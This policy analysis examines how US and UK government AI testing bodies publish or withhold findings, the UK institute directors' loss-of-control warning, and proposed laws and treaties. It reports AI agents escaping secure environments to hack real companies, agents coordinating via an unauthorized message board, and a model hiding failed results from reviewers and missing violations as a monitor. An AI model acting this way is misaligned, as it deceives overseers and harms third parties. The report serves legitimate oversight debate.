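Delaying publication would deal with much of this. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw privately, give it time to write a patch, and publish afterward. The center could do the same with American models, and Bessent's clearinghouse could tell it when the fixes had gone out. An indefinite stop needs a stronger justification than a short delay, because test results don't help an attacker much once the flaw is patched or the model is replaced.

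The center's own reports show that partial publication works. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the staff described a private set of 30 malicious requests, covering tasks such as sabotage and evading defenses, and gave the results without printing the requests. They reported that GLM-5.2 refused most of them but never refused any of ten exploit-development tasks. That could help a criminal find a free model for developing exploits. The center published the finding anyway, presumably because businesses deciding whether to use the model needed to know. Customers of American models could argue that they need such information too.

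Withholding a conclusion that a model is dangerous leaves customers, other governments and the operators of power grids or hospitals unable to prepare. The strongest objection to publishing American test results is that the most capable models are American, so a report on them would describe the best tools available to an attacker. That may justify more caution about details and a longer delay, but it doesn't justify withholding the conclusion.

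### Objections from Congress and outside critics

Budd objected first, in a 26 June letter asking Cairncross and Kratsios to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's efforts to secure important computer systems and praised the NSA's expertise. But he thought the NSA and the center should work together and that open findings helped other researchers and the private organizations that build AI tests.

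Senator Ted Budd's argument was mostly about competition with China. He pointed out that the center had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's, so that businesses could avoid unsafe products. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the senator's office, presents the request as a way to keep America's competitive edge. Budd belongs to the president's party and wanted the reports back without sharing the fears of AI that the administration often dismisses.

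However, competitiveness is a narrow reason to publish. An official who cares mainly about competition could publish a report that DeepSeek is easy to hijack and withhold one showing the same about an American model. Both evaluations Budd cited were of Chinese models, and the center was releasing such reports again three weeks after his letter. His point about helping researchers applies equally to American models.

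The AP dates Congress's questions about the center's missing reports to August, which overlooks Budd's letter. On 3 August, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to six senior officials, including Bessent, Lutnick and Cairncross. In the letter, from the U.S. Senate (2026), they did not mention the publication stop. They asked about the rules behind it all:

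- what public process and standards the administration uses to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict
- which agencies and officials evaluate the risk, and what part the center plays
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and under what legal authority
- how a company can present technical evidence or appeal
- how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk

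The senators also raised competitiveness, arguing that customers may choose a Chinese model if they cannot predict when Washington will restrict an American one. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if needed. That format makes sense because a government may have to hide the details of an attack, but it can usually explain who decides, by what standard and with what right of appeal.

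Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the center "was blocked from publishing model assessment reports" (Khanna, 2026). He also asked why it had stopped reporting on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, a task the White House had given it in 2025, and whether it would test for them in future. He wanted answers by 1 September. In November the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center.

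Khanna was right that the center's latest reports left out censorship. But the June instruction could not have started this, because the DeepSeek V4 Pro report of 1 May had already left it out.

He raised another disappearance, which Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and did not explain why. NIST's December list of the center's news also omits those agreements, although it has other gaps. Knowing that an agreement exists does not help an attacker, so the security argument does not apply here. Transformer complains more broadly that the administration has sidelined the center and that American vetting of AI models has little influence on what happens to them.

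Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the documents on the new review process. In September the government released 132 pages from Kratsios's office. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that officials had blacked out nearly everything, apart from details such as Kratsios's part in the discussions. He published a statement from Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, who called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and said it also led to avoidable mistakes.

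Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement later that month, but Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents on the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal may have a good legal basis, since the order classified the tests themselves. But without the documents, outsiders cannot check even whether the government follows its own procedure.

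### Findings that are missing, secret or altered

A government can keep an inconvenient finding from the public by preventing its testers from looking for it, keeping the result secret, or changing the result before publication. A secret finding can still guide officials, and a later government or a leak can reveal it. If nobody runs the test, officials know no more than the public. An altered finding is the most harmful because people may rely on it, when they would have had doubts if they had seen no result.

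The evidence of secrecy is by far the strongest, and it predates June 2026. Most of the center's more than 40 completed evaluations remain unpublished, and they include some of advanced models that companies had not yet released in May, according to Fortune (2026). Developers and officials may have seen many of them, and some of the results were probably dull. The public record contains no evidence of a specific warning that the center wanted to issue and officials suppressed. It does show that the government could easily suppress one, and that it told the center to stop publishing just as models became much better at hacking.

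The evidence that some tests were never run is weaker. The GLM-5.2 report describes its benchmarks in detail and lists none on censorship, whereas NIST had reported on censorship in DeepSeek's models in 2025. The center may have dropped those tests, or run them and withheld the results. Loss of control is the more serious case. Lutnick did not assign it to the center, and Trump limited the classified benchmark to hacking. Staff may still examine it privately, but no public instruction makes any of these agencies responsible for assessing it.

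No evidence has emerged that anyone altered a finding, though critics told the AP that the White House might do so. The center's reports give some reason to trust it, because they include results that do not suit the administration's message, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's low costs and the high hacking scores of American models.

Changes to a classified assessment would be hard to detect because outsiders would have no original to compare it with. The best check is a second tester with access to the same model. The British institute filled that role in July, when it and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together and found that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. In September, the White House asked companies to make the British testers wait for new American models until the US government had finished its own tests, which would have delayed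 this check.

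## The British institute's public warning about loss of control

On Sunday 29 November 2026, the UK institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about loss of control, warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. On Monday Burnham read parts of the four-page letter to a committee of MPs. His office published the whole letter that afternoon, and the institute posted it the same day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors wrote the letter less than six months after American officials reportedly told the US center to stop publishing test results.

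Burnham had asked for the letter to be made public, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His office did not say whether he had also asked the directors to write it. The letter probably did not surprise him, since he had been talking to the institute over the previous days. On the Saturday he had also asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind how worried they were about the pace of progress. The institute had an explainer on the same subject ready for Monday. The letter therefore looks more like a formal record of advice Burnham had already heard than an unprompted alarm.

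### The incidents that came before

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. OpenAI's agents, which had communicated through an unauthorized message board, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

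The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident the same month. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, published a week later, staff had set AI agents a hacking challenge and run it 122 times with several models. The agents had open internet access, and staff had switched off some safety filters. In 10 of the runs, about 8%, an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

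The 122 runs covered several models, so the 8% is not the failure rate of any single model. But the incident gave the directors first-hand evidence for their later warning. The institute's own specialists had failed to keep agents under control in a test they had designed, and found out only when data left their systems.

The disclosure is also good evidence that the institute can publish bad news. It embarrassed a government body, and UK AISI followed it in October with the inquiry into Anthropic's Mythos 5. But the institute might have struggled to keep an attack on real organizations secret, since the victims could have traced it.

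On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. She asked what the government had concluded from the Hugging Face attack, what rules there were on reporting such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments by companies were still enough. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had a conflict of interest because he had taken a global lobbying job with Anthropic and meant to go on chairing ARIA, a public body that funds AI research. Narayan made a written statement to Parliament (HCWS314) on 7 September, eleven days before Onwurah's deadline for a reply.

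A second committee came close to the directors' conclusion before the directors reached it. Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. On 18 November, it wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". It listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of a "power to stop".

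In the last full week of November, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attackers.

### The directors' three claims

The directors' first claim is that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. Burnham read out the passage containing this claim, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

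*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two figures that show how much AI companies use AI for research. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

These figures measure how much work the companies hand to AI, not how much faster they progress. If the AI-led 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, all the work would take 74% as long, a speedup of about 1.35 times (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger if AI also helps with the remaining work or tries ideas nobody had time for, or smaller if experiments have to wait for computing power. Both figures come from the developers, so the institute depends on companies for evidence about automation as well as for models to test.

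The directors called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and whether AI could ever build more capable AI without any human involvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* is similarly cautious. It says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It also gives reasons why progress could slow.

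Some press coverage left out this caution. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, attributes to the directors the view that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment on the passage he had just read.

The second claim is that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". According to Faisal, the directors wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". They saw no reliable evidence that today's techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

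This is the firmest of the three claims, and the institute had made much the same point in its 2025 research agenda. The directors reported a lack of evidence that the techniques will work, but did not claim to have evidence that they will fail.

The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Faisal also describes, help explain the concern. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them. That rose to 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In 85% of runs, it suspected it was being tested.

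Those results matter because much research on control relies on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A monitor that misses half the violations even after reading the reasoning behind them is a poor safeguard. A model that usually suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would elsewhere, which makes good results harder to trust. Outsiders have trouble checking how well companies handle these problems. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

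The directors' third claim combines the other two. They expected AI systems to do more of the work of developing AI, which would speed it up, while people became less able to monitor those systems. They concluded that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They introduced this with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". The passages that Burnham, Reuters and Faisal quote contain no probability or date.

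*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's newer figures on the speed of AI progress, which come from hacking. In the 2025 estimate, the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone doubled about every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every five months multiplies it by about 5.3.

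That is strong evidence that one dangerous ability is growing quickly. But to show that capabilities are outpacing control, the institute would also need to measure how fast control is improving, and nobody has a comparable number for that. The third claim therefore rests on the directors' judgment, which may be why they hedged it heavily.

### What Burnham did with the letter

Burnham gave his evidence to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of House of Commons committees question the prime minister. He told them that he was "drawing a line in the sand" and that people had to stay in control of AI. He also credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset".

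He proposed four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them. That evening his office published Burnham's two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

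Burnham's main aim is for the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety by the leaders' summit he will host that November, though he accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. The institute was due to publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This raises the institute's standing but also ties it to the prime minister's diplomacy. Testers who help write standards that their government is promoting abroad may find it harder to report that the standards don't work.

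At home, Burnham set up and chaired a Cabinet committee on AI. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, but he imposed no requirements on them. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Before the letter, the Budget had already put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

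The letter had no legal effect either, because British law attaches no consequences to a warning from the institute's directors. In *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, published in the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten, Fischer-Nielsen (2026) mentions that Anthropic had chosen to postpone its next model for safety reasons, which the institute could not have required it to do.

Fischer-Nielsen wrote that the letter had raised eyebrows around the world. In Britain, much of the early discussion turned to cyberattacks. Two days after Burnham's appearance, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", according to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). A second account would help someone whose bank goes offline, but it has little to do with the directors' main concern. Barker also doubted that Burnham would keep to his timetable,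 judging by his first four months in office.

### Whether the warning was inconvenient

The letter is strong evidence against the fear that dropping "safety" from the institute's name would silence it on loss of control. Twenty-one months after the renaming, its directors raised the subject in a public letter to the prime minister. Together with the research teams the institute set up in 2025, the letter makes it hard to argue that the institute had abandoned the subject.

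It is less clear that the institute told its government something unwelcome. A finding is unwelcome if it would deprive the government of something it wants, such as growth, a technological lead or good relations with companies.

There is a good case that this one qualifies. Labour ministers had promoted AI as a source of growth since January 2025, including when they renamed the institute, and Fischer-Nielsen says Burnham's government had a looser AI policy than the rest of Europe. The directors' warning undermines that policy, because it is harder for ministers to urge schools, hospitals and businesses to rely on AI models if nobody can ensure that the models behave as intended. The warning also concerned the work of American companies, only weeks after news that the White House had stopped holding up British tests of their models. Burnham seems to have recognised the diplomatic risk, since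 he took care to credit the word "guardrails" to President Trump.

But by November the warning also suited Burnham. He had become prime minister only in July, so he could change course without disowning his own record. In September he had promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and the letter gave him an authoritative reason to do so. He told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had just given voters a concrete reason to worry, and a cross-party committee had already published a similar warning. Some people at the AI companies had also told him intervention was needed, so he had less reason to fear offending them.

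The directors' wording also made the warning less risky to issue. In the passages that Burnham, Reuters and Faisal quote, the directors did not call any model or company unacceptable, or ask the government to block a release or give up an investment. They named OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies using AI in their research, which both do openly. A general warning about "the current course" spreads responsibility across the whole industry and every government, so Burnham could agree with all of it and still put off legislation.

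The second answer is more convincing for now, because Burnham has not yet had to give up anything he wanted. That could change if the G20 talks fail and he has to choose between a British law and good relations with the companies. The letter shows that the directors were willing to give a prime minister a grave and uncertain assessment. It is much weaker evidence that the public would hear such an assessment from them if he objected, because he chose to publish this one, and people outside government might never have known about it otherwise.

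## What a law can and cannot protect

Andy Burnham could have kept his directors' letter private, because no law governs what a prime minister does with the UK institute's advice. British ministers created the institute by announcement, and the US Commerce Department set up the US center by internal decision, so their successors can change either body the same way. No change to either body's name, remit or department since January 2025 needed a vote in Parliament or Congress.

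### What each protection would add

An act could give a testing body specific duties. If Parliament required the UK institute to test for loss of control, a minister who wanted to stop the tests would have to ask Parliament to change the law or tell staff to break it. A name written into an act would also be safer, since Trump's "Super Intelligence" order did not change the wording of statutes. But a duty to test would guarantee little about the quality of the tests, because an official could meet it with two junior staff and an easy benchmark.

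A fixed term would protect the director, provided the law also limited the grounds for dismissal. Officials reportedly pushed Collin Burns out of the US center within days because of where he had worked. Under such a law, they would have had to show misconduct or incapacity.

A separate budget line would stop the parent agency from spending the body's money on something else. In the United States, Congress first authorizes a sum, which is only permission, and then appropriates the money, usually year by year. For fiscal 2026 it appropriated "up to $10 million" for the center, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That wording sets a maximum but no minimum.

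A duty to publish would make it obvious when the center stopped publishing. If the law had set a deadline for a report on each major model, the first missed deadline would have revealed the reported halt of June 2026. Lawmakers could still make exceptions for attack code and unfixed flaws.

A power to require access would end the testers' dependence on companies' goodwill. The UK institute needs such a power more than the US center does, but a British law could not always secure access. During the American ban on foreign users in June, a British order to hand over Anthropic's models would have conflicted with the ban, and the company would probably have obeyed the US government.

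### Obernolte's bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has tried twice to write the center into law. The House Science Committee approved his first bill, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had endorsed, on 11 September 2024. That is the last action listed in the committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). In February 2025, with the center's future in doubt, Obernolte said, "We're going to try again this year" (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*). He introduced the second bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June 2026.

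The 2024 bill's stated purpose was to ensure American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, but the 2026 bill drops those words. A law protects whatever remit the majority wants when it passes, so a law passed in 2026 could have made the loss of "safety" harder to reverse.

The House Science Committee approved the new bill 29–0 on 25 June. The bill's text, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, giving the body its fourth name. The director would have to evaluate systems from both American developers and foreign adversaries, so an official who ordered the center to test only Chinese models would be breaking the law. The director would also have to work on defenses against jailbreaks and model theft, and set up a process for voluntary testing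 agreements.

The director would also gain a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That would put the center's informal access to the White House in writing, where Congress could see it.

House Science Committee members added a task that Lutnick had left out. By voice vote, they approved an amendment from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, on trends in "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development", according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. Such research is close to recursive self-improvement, and the amendment would be the first time Congress assigned the center any part of the loss-of-control problem.

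The bill is much weaker on publication. The director "may" publish an evaluation if he or she thinks it appropriate. The committee voted on the bill 16 days after The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing. Under the bill, that instruction would still have been lawful, or at least easy to enforce, because the Commerce Secretary appoints the director and the text sets no fixed term or limits on dismissal.

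The center would need a company's consent to publish any information the company had given it, and no American government, federal or local, could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. It is unclear whether test results count as information the company provided. If they do, a developer could block the center from publishing a report on its model.

The nearest thing to a duty to warn is an annual report to two congressional committees. It would have to cover new capabilities that could affect national security, including ones the director thinks AI may plausibly gain in the next few years. But the Commerce Secretary would submit it, and the text does not require anyone to publish it.

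Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the current allocation and less than a quarter of the British institute's budget. He called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment raising it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the funding before the bill went further. The section would expire five years after enactment, so the center would need reauthorization from Congress in about 2031.

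The bill seems to have stalled. The American Institute of Physics' legislative record, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action after the committee's vote as of mid-November. The bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers before a new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Rival bills

Obernolte was also working on a broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft of early June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have established the center in law with $300 million over three years, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. The center would have certified private "independent verification organizations", which would audit large AI developers and report to the center. Advocacy groups and Democrats attacked the draft because it would override many state AI laws.

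In July the same six sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The sponsors moved the job of licensing verifiers from the center to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) does not mention the center.

The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a verifier and let it see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. Such a risk involves a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The listed causes include a model evading its developer's control.

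The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

None of the other bills described here gives an outside finding such a direct route to a government order. But the Secretary would only have to consider the referral, and is also responsible for promoting American technology. Another gap is that the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets the under secretary raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

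| Protection | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Named duties | Yes, including tests of American systems | Yes, for an under secretary who licenses private verifiers |
| Protected director | No term, no limits on dismissal | Commerce Secretary appoints the under secretary; the sponsors' summary gives no term |
| Own budget | $20 million a year authorized | None in the summary |
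| Duty to publish | Optional, plus a yearly report to Congress | Falls on developers; Congress receives emergency orders |
| Power to require access | None | Yes, for verifiers at the largest developers |

The main Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, is milder than either. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it in February 2026. It would task the center with helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. The center would assess AI systems using public information or information that companies volunteered. Its 17 functions range from weapons safeguards to a list of occupations that need more training, and none concerns loss of control.

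In October, one of the Democrats, Maria Cantwell, published her own principles for AI legislation, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most drastic change, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and begun reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. It would have far more power than the center but no more independence from the president, who can dismiss the head of a cabinet department at will. The bill's only step toward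 independence is an advisory board of experts.

### The British plan and the October measures

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate the following year to make AI companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and to turn the UK institute into an arm's-length body. This would have put more distance between the institute and ministers, because a department funds an arm's-length body but does not run it from day to day.

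Three months after promising a law to make the UK institute an arm's-length body, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it. Parliament has not passed such a law, and the institute's move to the Cabinet Office in 2026 brought it closer to ministers. Arm's-length status would not have fully protected it anyway, because ministers can create some arm's-length bodies without an act of Parliament and close them the same way.

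The government returned to the subject on 12 October 2026, the day after news that the White House had stopped holding up British tests. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the institute would evaluate the newest models and work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but it attaches no legal power to either job.

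The Cabinet Office said the government would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI risks to hospitals, utilities and other essential services, including loss of control. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, described this more firmly, as planned amendments that would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. An industry executive he quoted said the effect would depend on which organizations the rules covered and how they defined an incident.

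Mandatory reports would help the institute learn about failures it now discovers late or by chance. But the Cabinet Office expected to settle the details with the "operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests that the reporting duties would fall mainly on services that use AI. A developer could still refuse to provide a model for testing.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Narayan (2026) drew a comparison with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier laws had failed because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The comparison is awkward because the institute has expertise but lacks legal power. Unlike the 1833 inspectors, who had a legal right to enter a mill, its hundred or more technical experts have no right to see a model. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever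 necessary" and asked companies not to release systems they could not adequately control.

### Statutory protection in practice

Laws have not stopped President Trump from removing people from posts that Congress created. On 1 August 2025 he fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak job figures and cut its estimates for the two previous months. He said, without evidence, that the numbers were rigged. The Senate had confirmed her for a four-year term, but the law says a commissioner serves the full term "unless sooner removed".

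In April 2026 President Trump reportedly fired the whole National Science Board, which helps set policy for the National Science Foundation. Its 24 members are scientific experts with six-year terms. AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026) reports that members received termination emails and that the White House made no formal announcement. A statute has required the board since the 1950s, but it did not protect the members from being fired.

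Stronger wording, such as a protected term for the center's director, might no longer hold up in court. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* case arose when Trump dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Congress had protected from removal without cause. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) lists the ruling among those that have newly constrained agencies' independence, and predicts that neutral technical oversight by such agencies will erode.

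The duty to publish worked better in the McEntarfer case. An old statute requires the Bureau of Labor Statistics to publish employment figures every month. The bureau's next report came out on schedule five weeks after she left and showed that employers had added only 22,000 jobs. Staff may have felt pressure that outsiders could not see, but the dismissal did not keep the bad news from the public. This is only one case, but it suggests that Obernolte's committee could have done more for the center by changing "may" to "shall" in the publication clause than by giving its director a fixed term.

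The wider history of American agencies suggests that statutes offer more protection. The political scientist David E. Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), studied agencies created from 1946 to 1997 and found that 62% had since ended. Political turnover was one of the main causes. He later found that agencies designed to be insulated from the president lasted longer than others. Selection may explain part of that difference, since Congress probably tries hardest to protect agencies that already have strong support.

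Survival is also a poor measure of independence, because an agency that does what the president wants is unlikely to be closed. The US center has survived since 2023, but it no longer issues separate reports on American models.

### The Office for Budget Responsibility

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the British economy and public finances, is a more encouraging example. The Chancellor of the Exchequer also set it up without a law, in May 2010, but Parliament established it in law the next year.

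The 2011 act requires the OBR to produce forecasts at least twice a year and to publish its reports. It lets the OBR decide how to do this work and entitles it to any government information it reasonably needs. The Chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a House of Commons committee. The OBR regularly publishes forecasts that embarrass the government, and people expect it to, so an unfavourable forecast need not look like officials rebelling.

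In September 2022 the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, was still able to announce very large tax cuts without asking the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) for a forecast, although it had offered to prepare one. This was legal because the act required two forecasts a year but did not cover major announcements in between. Parliament changed the law in 2024, so if the Treasury now announces a sufficiently large measure without requesting an assessment, the OBR must produce one anyway.

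What triggers an AI institute's reports would matter as much as the duty to publish them. A law that required one report a year would let ministers delay publication until a crisis had passed. Parliament could instead require a published assessment within a fixed number of weeks after a developer releases a new frontier model, or after the institute's own test results cross a stated threshold.

The comparison with the OBR is weaker on access. The government already holds most of the information the OBR needs, and an act of Parliament can order a department to share it. The institute needs access to models that belong mainly to American companies. Without that access, it might find very little, even if it were free to publish everything it found.

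### Evaluators outside government

Some who doubt that a government body can stay independent want to move the testing elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, which Congress would create and the government would oversee. It would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, fund their work with fees from companies that choose to join, and decide which auditor examines which developer.

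A company that picks its own private auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act would require proof that verifiers are independent of the AI industry, but it has the same weakness because each developer would still hire its own. Its sponsors seem to have recognized this danger, since the bill would require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report every year on whether verifiers remain independent. The president cannot fire the Comptroller General, so this official is better protected than anyone who would examine the models.

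The clearinghouse's funding looks fragile because the fees are optional. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out, and one that has just received a bad result can leave. Only a handful of frontier developers could pay, so each departure would take away a large part of the money. Mandatory fees would fix this, but Congress would have to impose them on companies that now take part voluntarily.

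Accreditation shows the public that an auditor is competent, but it doesn't give the auditor the right to examine a model without its safeguards or to see its training records. Congress could strengthen both proposals by combining the clearinghouse's neutral assignment of auditors with the FRONTIER Act's rights of access, but private auditors would still lack governments' secret knowledge of weapons.

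The government would still have power over private auditors. Several private firms would be harder to silence than one office in the Commerce Department, but whoever runs the clearinghouse could withdraw a firm's accreditation, and after *Slaughter* the president could probably choose who runs it. Export controls would also apply to private auditors, so during the June ban an accredited auditor would have had no more right to Fable 5 than any other customer.

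## Whether such an institute would declare a risk that halts training

None of the American bills or British plans would let a finding by the US center or the UK institute stop AI training. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit based in the Netherlands, has proposed a treaty that would.

### What the treaty would ask the institutes to decide

The nonprofit's director, Otto Barten, described the idea in a November 2024 *Time* article, also published online as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. Countries that signed, including at least the United States and China, would halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to loss of control. Barten wanted the AI safety institutes to decide what counted as too close.

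*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turned this into a list of treaty provisions. The institutes would set the computing threshold above which the treaty covers a model, and revise it as training methods change. That is a large power, because the thresholds in other proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations. The institutes would also approve how often testers examine a model during training, and judge whether its risk was unacceptable because of loss of control, some other malfunction or deliberate misuse. A formal statement that a model's risk was unacceptable would be a halt finding.

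The provisions are unclear about who would stop the training. Scholefield and colleagues' abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". In the paper's recommendations, the institutes make the finding and the governments "should ensure its development is paused". Under the recommendations, a government could receive a finding that calls for a halt and fail to act on it.

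In Barten's article, every signatory would halt potentially unsafe training, whereas the paper recommends pausing only the model that the institutes judged dangerous. A pause under the paper's recommendations would mostly set back the country with the leading developer, while its rivals caught up.

The biggest ambiguity is what happens when testers can't tell whether a risk is unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues write that institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they attach the pause to a finding that the risk is unacceptable, which shifts that burden to the institute. If training stops only after such a finding, a government that wants to continue needs its testers only to stay silent, which is much easier to arrange than the signed clearance it would need if doubt were enough to stop training.

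A strict rule to stop training when in doubt might halt all frontier training at once. Scholefield and colleagues themselves cite the UK institute's view that tests cannot certify a system as safe. A rule that halts training only when the institute finds a risk is more practical, but it depends much more on the institute's independence.

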